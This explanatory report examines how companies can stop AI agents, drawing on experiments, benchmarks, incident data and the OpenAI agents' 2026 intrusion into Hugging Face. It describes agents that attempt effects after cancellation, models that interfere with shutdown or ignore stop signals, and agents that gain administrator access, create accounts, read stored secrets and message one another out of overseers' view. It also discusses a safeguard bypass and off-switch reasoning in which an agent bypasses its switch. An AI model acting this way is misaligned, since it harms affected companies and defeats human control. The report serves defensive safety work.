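Zhu and Wang tested whether a fence stops work that began before the stop. Their suite has 17 cases, each with a registered expected outcome. In the central comparison, a worker starts a job and reports that its effect is ready. The test program then sends a cancellation, and the worker acknowledges it but attempts the effect anyway.

| What the operator did | Late effects attempted | Late effects accepted |
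|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | 2 |
| Also retired the agent's grant, without a fence | 1 | 1 |
| Also installed a fence where the effect commits | 2 | 0 |

The job and the timing were the same in each case, so the fence accounts for the difference. The fence also worked after a restart, and against a second process that still had records from before the stop. In other cases, the software correctly avoided marking the stop as complete when evidence was missing, and it let shared work continue under a separate, valid grant.

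All 17 outcomes matched. A separately written checker agreed and rejected all 44 altered records that Zhu and Wang used to test it. The scope is narrow because the effects were only inert entries in a local ledger. The suite is good evidence that cancellation alone isn't enough and that this implementation follows its design, but it can't show how often late effects occur in a company or whether a bank's system could install such a fence.

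### When an agent gains by accepting a stop

Stopping an agent could be easier or harder depending on whether the model cooperates. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyze when a rational agent would leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot has the same goals as a person but is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information because the person knows the action's value and the robot has only beliefs about it.

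Suppose the accounts-payable agent is 80% sure that a payment is right. Making the payment is worth 10 to the company if it is right and costs 30 if it is wrong. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a reviewer who always decides correctly, only a correct payment goes ahead, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 6 more than acting at once.

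In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the person, the gain from waiting for a perfect reviewer is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }.

The first term is what the agent would give up by switching itself off, 8 in the example. The second is the expected loss from bad payments if it acted alone, 6 in the example. The gain is the smaller of the two because the agent compares waiting with the better of its alternatives. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the gain is never negative, but it disappears as the agent becomes certain. If the reviewer does make mistakes, the gain can become a loss. The last column assumes a reviewer who stops every bad payment but also blocks one good payment in ten.

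| Agent's confidence that the payment is right | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting, perfect reviewer | Gain from waiting, imperfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −1 |

With the imperfect reviewer, the agent does better by bypassing the switch once its confidence exceeds about 97%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would be right not to let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. An accounts-payable agent could reason the same way about a tired clerk. But the calculation uses the agent's own confidence, and an agent fooled by a convincing false invoice is also confident. A long record of clean payments could also make an agent more confident, giving it less reason to wait.

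The game describes an ideal agent that works out expected values and wants only what the person wants. Language models aren't built that way, so we can't use the game to predict what a particular model will do. It does show that an agent's willingness to be stopped can depend on its doubt about its own judgment and its trust in the person at the switch, neither of which a company controls very well.

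### Whether agents obey a stop signal

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) used a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test whether agents obey a stop signal. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests and placed a stop signal in the second web page that each agent opened. Every agent that had not refused the request on its own received the signal. The main measure is how many of these agents halted at once, before any harmful action. Lee and colleagues also showed the signals to agents doing 250 ordinary tasks.

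| Type of signal | Harmful runs halted at the signal | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by a learning algorithm | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimized string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The halting rates are averages over 13 combinations of model and agent type. Rates for individual combinations vary widely, and the highest was 98.1%. Across all signals, GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and Gemma 4 halted 8.9% of the time. When the agent's standing instructions were to ignore stop signals, the learned text worked in 16.4% of cases.

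The signals also stopped harmless agents. The handwritten command was nearly as effective as the learned text against harmful agents, but it also stopped almost every ordinary task. Lee and colleagues conclude that none of the four signals is selective enough between harmful and harmless agents for real use.

These results come from single runs on web tasks, and Lee and colleagues tested ordinary tasks with only one model. The setting also differs from a company stopping its own agent, because a website owner can only show text to a visiting agent, while a company can revoke credentials and block payments. The benchmark is best read as evidence about how well text stops agents, and it overstates even that, because a real agent might never open the page that contains the signal.

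An agent may also fail to detect a stop signal it receives. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measured whether agents obey a halt signal that a live server sends during a task. Some agents prioritized finishing the task over stopping. The OpenAI models rarely detected the signal, while Gemini detected it and stopped. An agent that misses the signal keeps making payments even though it has not refused to stop.

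The agent also has to judge whether a request to stop is genuine. If it obeys any text that tells it to stop, a fraudster can stop a finance department's agent with an email. If it has learned to distrust instructions in documents, it may ignore a real request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is a method for inserting shutdown requests into an agent's task and recording the response. To help the agent identify genuine requests, it lets the agent check a digital signature. The signature shows who sent the request, but the agent can still decide to keep working.

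According to Perez, models from several vendors have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests. A kill switch must therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent should have no credentials that can change the switch, and the switch should work even if the agent never reads the request. Perez also warns that an AI system can manipulate the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it, so proof that the agent has stopped should come from the payment system's records. A firmer instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't meet these requirements, because it is only one of many inputs that affect the model's behavior.

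### A stop drill for the accounts-payable agent

A company can turn these experiments into a drill by starting a realistic job, stopping it partway through, and measuring what happens afterwards. This drill isn't an established test. It needs a copy of the payment system with a simulated bank, a batch of invoices, a sub-agent that writes to suppliers, and unrelated work, such as payroll, on the same payment service.

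Suppose the operator orders a stop at 10:00:00, and the console reports the agent as stopped at 10:00:20. The payment log shows two payments before that report, one at 10:00:50, and six more at 17:00, when a scheduled batch ran. The company would record four measures:

| Measure | How to take it | Result in this invented drill |
|---|---|---|
| Late effects | Count the effects that committed after the console reported the stop | 7 |
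| Time to last effect | Measure from the stop order to the last effect in any system | 7 hours |
| Surviving credentials | Try each credential with a harmless request at every system that might accept it | 1 of 5 |
| Wrongly stopped work | Count the jobs outside the stopped license that failed or had to wait | 30 salary payments |

On the console, the stop appears to take 20 seconds. The payment at 10:00:50 suggests that a tool was already running when the agent stopped, and the six at 17:00 went out because nobody disabled the batch. Someone still has to account for the two payments before 10:00:20, although they aren't late effects. The surviving credential did no harm this time, but anything that still has it can use it later.

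The measures have to be read together, because shutting down the whole payment service would bring late effects to zero but leave even more staff unpaid. In this example the company does badly on both measures, since salaries stopped while supplier payments continued.

**When to stop the agent.** Random timing would miss many faults. If an invoice takes three minutes to process and the payment is in transit for two seconds of that, only about one random stop in 90 will hit the transit. The drill should therefore place stops deliberately:

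- while an approval gate is waiting and another action is due in the same step;
- after the payment system has accepted a payment but before it commits;
- while a blocking tool is running;
- just after the agent has handed work to a sub-agent.

A further test should pause the agent after a payment and then resume it, to see whether it pays twice.

The count should continue until the last scheduled job, the last automatic retry and the longest credential lifetime have passed. An hour-long count would have missed the 17:00 batch. On a test system, engineers can usually move the clock forward instead of waiting.

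To test the switch against an uncooperative agent, the company should repeat the drill with a simple script in the agent's place. The script ignores the cancellation, retries every refused payment, and tries every credential the agent would have held. If it produces more effects after the stop than the real agent did, the switch depends partly on the agent's cooperation. A script is also easier to use than a model that has to be made to misbehave, and it behaves the same way each time.

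Some faults appear every time, like the 577 actions that escaped in Khan's random workflows, and a few runs of the drill are enough to find them. Faults that depend on timing need many more. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1%, which is practical because most of the drill can run automatically. The company should repeat the drill whenever it changes the framework, adds a tool or connects a new payment service.

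A test copy can leave out a forgotten key or an old scheduled job that causes trouble in the live system. An occasional live drill with one-cent payments to the company's own account would help find these. If the drill is unannounced, it also measures how long staff take to notice a problem and decide to act, which can be most of the delay in stopping an agent.

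## How agents have been stopped in practice

A drill can show whether a stop works, but not whether anyone would notice a real fault and use the stop in time. Incident records are better evidence of that. Perez has coded a large set of these records, and for a few cases in 2026 the companies involved have published when they detected the problem, made a decision and halted the system.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

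The AI Incident Database is a public catalog of harms and near harms that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used 80 incidents from the May 2026 snapshot to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the remaining 1,400 without access to each other's answers. The models coded whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

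Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
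| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The category in the last row is the closest to a kill switch and also the smallest. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example of the first category. Microsoft took it offline in 2016, within a day of its launch, after it began producing racist posts.

For each incident that was not stopped, Perez asked whether someone could have used an existing switch or legal power to stop it. If neither existed, Perez recorded whether the law or the technology was missing. The law was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents without an available stop. But for agentic systems, the technology was missing more often than the law. Perez defines these as systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. The counts below are calculated from Perez's totals and percentages.

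| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal power missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez emphasizes the last two columns, where technology accounts for 30 of the 35 agentic cases. The column before them may matter more to a company with its own agents, because it covers cases where a better kill switch would not have helped. In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, a stop was available but not used.

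Few of these agentic systems resemble an accounts-payable agent. Physical harm occurred in 81 of the 120 incidents, and the 30 cases of missing technology involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots and 6 software agents. Perez found only two cases of resistance to being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

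### How reliable the incident data is

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most incidents had no stop, so two coders who assigned the categories at random, in roughly the right proportions, would have agreed about 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

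Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For feasibility, it was only 0.32, with raw agreement of 60%. Perez points out that kappa can look too low when one category dominates. Still, the finding that most incidents had no stop is much firmer than the division between unused and missing stops. If Perez had resolved the contested cases the other way, the share with no stop would have risen from 80% to about 86%.

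The models could agree and still be wrong. Perez deliberately chose 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the coding of five. The models were also less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was, so the figures for agentic systems are among the least certain.

The 80% includes harms that were over before anyone could react, so it is not a failure rate for kill switches. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but under Perez's rules this does not count as a stop because the harm was already complete. A single payment to the wrong account would be classified the same way, even if the company suspended the agent that afternoon.

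The database also depends on public reports. A company that halts a faulty payment agent before anyone outside notices has little reason to publicize it, so the database probably underrepresents such cases. Deepfakes and other public harms are more likely to appear than failures inside a finance department. The median incident dates from 2024, so the database is a poor guide to how companies handle agents deployed since then.

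### A service outage at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. The test led to a serious intrusion at another company, but the first failure was an ordinary outage of a shared internal service. OpenAI gives the times in a technical report published that August.

The agents under test used the service to obtain software packages. They also began using it to leave messages for one another, which nobody had intended. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the test and found the messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

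Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and signs that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version with the known weaknesses blocked went online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

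The responders quickly did much of what a good shutdown requires. But they treated the compromised service as the problem and let agents return to the same kind of work before anyone had established why the agents attacked it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the message board existed or understand how significant the agents' communication was.

A finance department could make the same mistake after finding strange edits in its supplier file. It might restore the file, change the password and put the agent back to work while the instruction that caused the edits is still in the agent's inbox. Before restoring the agent's license, somebody should be able to explain what it was trying to do and why it won't try again.

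### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. In July, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for material that would help them complete their tests. Both companies had to stop the same activity, and for several days neither knew the other was involved.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9, 02:28 | The earliest agent action that Hugging Face later recovered |
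| July 11, 04:38 | The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13, 14:14 | The last recovered action |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its data is affected |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
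| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks new runs of the test |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that all work with the main model's family has been shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, found after that report |

The times of the first and last recovered actions come from Hugging Face's forensic report, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the other times come from OpenAI.

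Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its anomaly-detection software. The trade publication SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model separated security signals from routine activity, and that several signals together revealed the compromise. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, according to Dubach's personal blog. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the entire attack to an autonomous agent system but does not name an operator. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible.

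Hugging Face could do this because it acted on its own systems, but that protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until six days after the last recovered action.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. A company that plans to investigate its agents with another AI system should check beforehand that the system will perform the task.

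OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI's delay was mostly in detection. The alert on July 19 came more than eight days after the agents first obtained production data from Hugging Face, and responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. If the June 27 alert counts as detection, most of the delay was in deciding how to respond.

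OpenAI reports that agents still read 956 entries in its store of passwords, keys and other secrets during the last five and a half hours, and that one created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account, a surviving credential in the drill's terms, at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they began stopping runs. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

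Stopping one run had not removed the access material its agents had stored, and on July 19 agents based on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator rights. On July 29, another model version turned up, six days after the staff had reported a complete shutdown. They may have missed it because it had little traffic. Zhu and Wang's protocol would prevent such a stop from being declared complete only if the version was on the list of systems to check.

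This is OpenAI's own account, although it hired outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and independent researchers also reviewed the agents' behavior. The agents were running with reduced safeguards in a test that encouraged them to look for security flaws, so the case does not show how often ordinary business agents would do something similar. The difficulties in stopping them are more general, because many companies have shared credentials, incomplete lists of running agents, and on-call engineers who have to interpret ambiguous alerts.

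### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models it had released three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. No agent had run out of control, but the government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards.

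Amazon shared its findings with officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day, the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not withdraw them. The company says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received a formal directive at 5:21 p.m.

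Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, recorded when he lost access to Fable. He still had access at 9:01 p.m., and then ran a program that sent Fable a short request about once a minute. His requests began to fail at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive and nearly 9 hours after the call. Some of that time went to discussion rather than engineering, since Axios reports that Anthropic's executives spoke with the administration after learning that it would impose the restrictions.

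The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

A company that licenses agents by task class has the same problem if its systems can't distinguish the classes. Adding a field to the payment records, such as the supplier's country, takes little work in advance, but there may not be time to do it during an incident.

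The error message that Willison received recommended another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. A company's agent that ran on Fable and had no substitute would have stopped wherever it was, perhaps partway through a batch. An agent that switched models automatically would have kept working, but the evidence for its license would have come from Fable, not from the substitute. Companies should decide in advance which task classes may continue on a substitute, and test them on it.

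The government eased its restrictions in stages, approving Mythos for a set of U.S. organizations on June 26 and lifting the restrictions on both models on June 30. Fable became available worldwide on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses) to block the reported technique. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

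People still disagree about whether the stop was justified. Anthropic objected that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pause access. The system to stop was easy to identify, but the two sides disagreed about how much evidence a stop requires.

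### What the laboratories changed

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. The monitor looks for signs of deception, attempts to bypass safeguards, data theft and similar behavior. OpenAI had focused this monitoring on internal coding. The company now also monitors the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools.

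OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt work across the company by agent, workload or type of test.

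The new rule mainly changes what happens when staff are unsure. On June 27 responders saw no need to stop the run, so it continued. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof of a false alarm to let it continue. If responders had applied the rule to the July 19 alert and met both 30-minute targets, they would have paused the activity by about 13:03, before agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43. But a pause can take effect that quickly only if the tools to carry it out already work.

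OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after the breach, and people who design a monitor after an incident have the benefit of knowing what to look for. An earlier alarm also might not have changed the outcome, since OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the breach and the run continued. The claim is much more persuasive alongside the new rule about pausing.

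Some of OpenAI's other results are closer to business use. Its coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that the models were far less likely to attack out-of-scope systems when they ran with the product's normal instructions and software. Both results concern one type of test and come from the company that sells the product.

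Anthropic's changes mainly concern people who try to misuse its models. Before Fable's release, Anthropic and outside testers, including the U.S. government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. None found a method that worked broadly. Amazon's researchers reported their narrower method about two days after the release. Long testing can therefore give reasonable assurance against one kind of failure and still miss another, including when a company tests a monitor on its own agents.

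Anthropic now proposes to rate each bypass by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. It promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to watch for reports around the clock.

The two companies place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI's responders must pause unless they can show that an alert is false, while Anthropic commits to emergency measures once it has shown that a problem is severe. The difference may be reasonable, since pausing an internal test disrupts a few researchers, while withdrawing a public model affects a very large number of users. A company could use both rules in its finance department, pausing payments on any unexplained alert but requiring confirmation before shutting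 down every agent the company runs.

### Knowing which agent to stop, and when

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga argued that the hard part of using a kill switch is knowing in time which agent to stop. The Hugging Face case supports part of this objection. For more than a week after the breach began, OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but didn't know that it needed to, so a faster switch would have made no difference during that time.

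Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without identifying the agents. To contain damage, a company needs to know which of its systems an agent is reaching and which credentials it is using. To end the activity at its source, it also needs to know the agent's identity. If strange payments appear, the finance department can block payments under the affected credential before finding out whether an agent, a scheduled job or a person caused them. This is harder when several agents share a credential, as OpenAI's did, because blocking it stops all of them and the logs may not show which one was at fault.

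The remaining question is how sure someone has to be before stopping anything. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is correct, *H* the loss that a justified stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping is worthwhile on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose an accounts-payable agent makes 10,000 payments a month and 10 of them are wrong. A monitor flags 8 of the wrong payments and about 100 (1%) of the correct ones. Only 8 of the roughly 108 alerts are real, so *p* is about 7%.

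| Response to an alert | Cost if the alert is false | Loss prevented if it is real | Confidence needed | Justified at 7%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment and call the supplier | $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% | Yes |
| Stop the whole agent for a day | $2,000 | $15,000 | 12% | No |

These figures are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't wait for certainty before using a small stop. Holding one payment is worthwhile even though more than nine in ten alerts are false. Stopping the whole agent requires better evidence. If a second monitor of the same quality, using different information, flagged the same payment, the probability that the alert was correct would rise to about 86%, and stopping the agent would be easy to justify. A second monitor that examined the same data would add much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

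The monitor in this example also misses 2 of the 10 wrong payments, so the company still needs limits on payment amounts. The company might find those errors only when a supplier complains. Even then, it can easily fail to recognize the problem as its own, as OpenAI did when it messaged Hugging Face on July 17. OpenAI had read about the intrusion, but it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its data. Any incident plan would benefit from a step for checking whether one of the company's own agents could be the cause when a supplier or bank reports unusual activity.

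That check requires a current list of agents, with the credentials each one uses and the person who can stop it. The survey Okta cites suggests that many companies lack such control, but it only measures what managers believe their companies could do. OpenAI's staff believed on July 23 that they had shut down every version of the model. A company can test its list by picking an agent at random and asking the person named beside it to stop it, or by comparing the list with every credential the payment system accepted in the past month. Any credential that nobody can match to an agent or a person is a good candidate for revocation.

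## What other industries' stop controls and task licenses show

Trading firms, factories and railways had to stop fast or dangerous machinery long before AI agents existed, and aviation and medicine have long authorized people separately for each kind of work. The evidence is mostly regulators' orders, rules and standards. An order can detail how a control failed, but a rule only establishes which controls firms must have.

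### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Algorithmic trading is the closest case, because the software commits a company's money faster than people can follow. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That order settled the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

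Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code that replaced Power Peg and reused its activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

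When the market opened, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit. Knight would have passed it within a second at the average rate, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, and it lagged under the heavy volume. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. During the search,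 they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight noticed its problem quickly, unlike OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, but spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing it. A company with a faulty accounts-payable agent could lose time the same way. A natural first response is to go back to the previous prompt or model, but that helps only if the fault is in the new version. Blocking payments first gives staff time to find out where the fault is.

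Knight also had earlier warnings. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The previous October, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders.

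If a company runs eight copies of an agent and updates only seven, as Knight did with its servers, its tests apply only to those seven. This is harder to manage with agents than it was with Knight's servers, because software may start and stop copies as the workload changes. The fingerprint check that Kaptein and colleagues propose would catch an outdated copy if every copy had to pass it before starting a task.

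### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had applied to Knight for a year before the failure. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the whole firm. They must also block duplicate orders and orders whose price or size looks wrong. A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

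Knight's initial review listed the controls it had and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company could easily review its agents the same way, by checking all the approval gates without asking which payments can bypass them.

The main EU rule is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which has applied since January 2018. Article 12 requires trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm could cancel all its orders but couldn't cancel only those from one faulty algorithm.

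Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have sent more. Article 15 fits that fault better because it requires the system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. A similar limit could suspend an accounts-payable agent after, say, a third payment to the same supplier in one day.

Article 15 also requires firms to count an order toward their limits as soon as they send it. Some of Knight's limits did not count outstanding orders. Suppose an agent with a daily limit of $60,000 sends 20 payments an hour of $10,000 each, and the bank takes an hour to confirm each payment. If the limit counts only confirmed payments, the agent can send $200,000 before the count begins to rise.

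Other duties cover the whole life of a trading algorithm. The last column suggests what each might mean for an accounts-payable agent.

| When | What a trading firm must do | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Test away from live systems, set limits on orders and markets, and get approval from a designated person | Test on a copy of the payment system and set limits before the first live payment |
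| During trading | Have the trader and independent risk staff monitor activity, with alerts within five seconds | Have someone outside the department monitor payments too |
| Every year | Test systems and controls at twice the highest volumes of the past six months | Run a stop drill at twice the busiest day's volume |
| At shutdown | Avoid causing disorder in the market | Have staff ready to pay urgent invoices by hand |

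Each year the firm's risk staff must also write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. People still can't react quickly enough to some faults. At Knight's average rate, an alert that took five seconds would have arrived after about 7,400 trades, so firms have to rely mainly on automatic limits.

The rules also put controls outside the trading firm. A broker that gives clients direct access to a market must run its own checks on their orders, with limits that the clients can't change. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires markets to limit how many orders each member sends per second. A company can copy part of this arrangement by asking its bank to enforce a daily limit that none of the agent's credentials can raise.

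### Whether trading controls work

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule. The case shows that a rule can be in force for a year while a firm still lacks the controls it requires. It is weaker evidence of how those controls perform when a firm has them.

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators who fined the firm in 2024, its controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion reached an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. The automatic block stopped more than half of the order, and the slow pace of selling left time to cancel nearly all the rest. The warnings on the trader's screen were much less effective because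 the trader could dismiss them without reading them all.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Testing and record-keeping were less consistent. Some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests. The FCA asked two firms to formally attest that they were meeting the requirements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review relied on self-assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings, so it is better evidence that controls exist than that a kill switch works in an emergency.

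Many of the firms did a full new review of an algorithm before using it in another market, even if it had years of good results. Eide and Holt propose a similar rule for robots. Firms also began with small live trades and watched them closely. An accounts-payable agent could start the same way, with small invoices.

Trading orders follow standard formats, and an exchange can cancel an order that hasn't been filled. Most companies lack these two advantages and can't, for example, recall an email. When an exchange rejects its order, a conventional trading algorithm also doesn't look for another way to trade, but an AI agent might.

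### Why cutting power at once can be wrong

Factories have several ways to stop a machine because suddenly cutting power can be dangerous. The motor that moves a heavy robot arm can also slow it down, so without power the arm may keep moving until friction or a mechanical brake stops it. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, therefore defines three stop categories. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* explains them using the similar American standard. The right-hand column applies them to an agent.

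| Category | Machine | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | Revoke all credentials and end the process immediately |
| 1 | Use power to bring the machine to a stop, then remove it | Block payments, give the agent a minute to record its work, then revoke and end |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a stop and leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials valid |

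iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarizes an older edition of ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard. Under that edition, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 is not allowed because the machine would still have the power to move. By the same reasoning, pausing an agent while its credentials still work is not an emergency stop.

A category 1 stop cuts a machine's power after a delay that the machine can't extend. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for one industrial robot controller, describes category 1 as the default. The motors bring the robot to a stop, and the controller removes power after about one second. An agent's minute for recording its work should also end on a timer that the agent can't extend.

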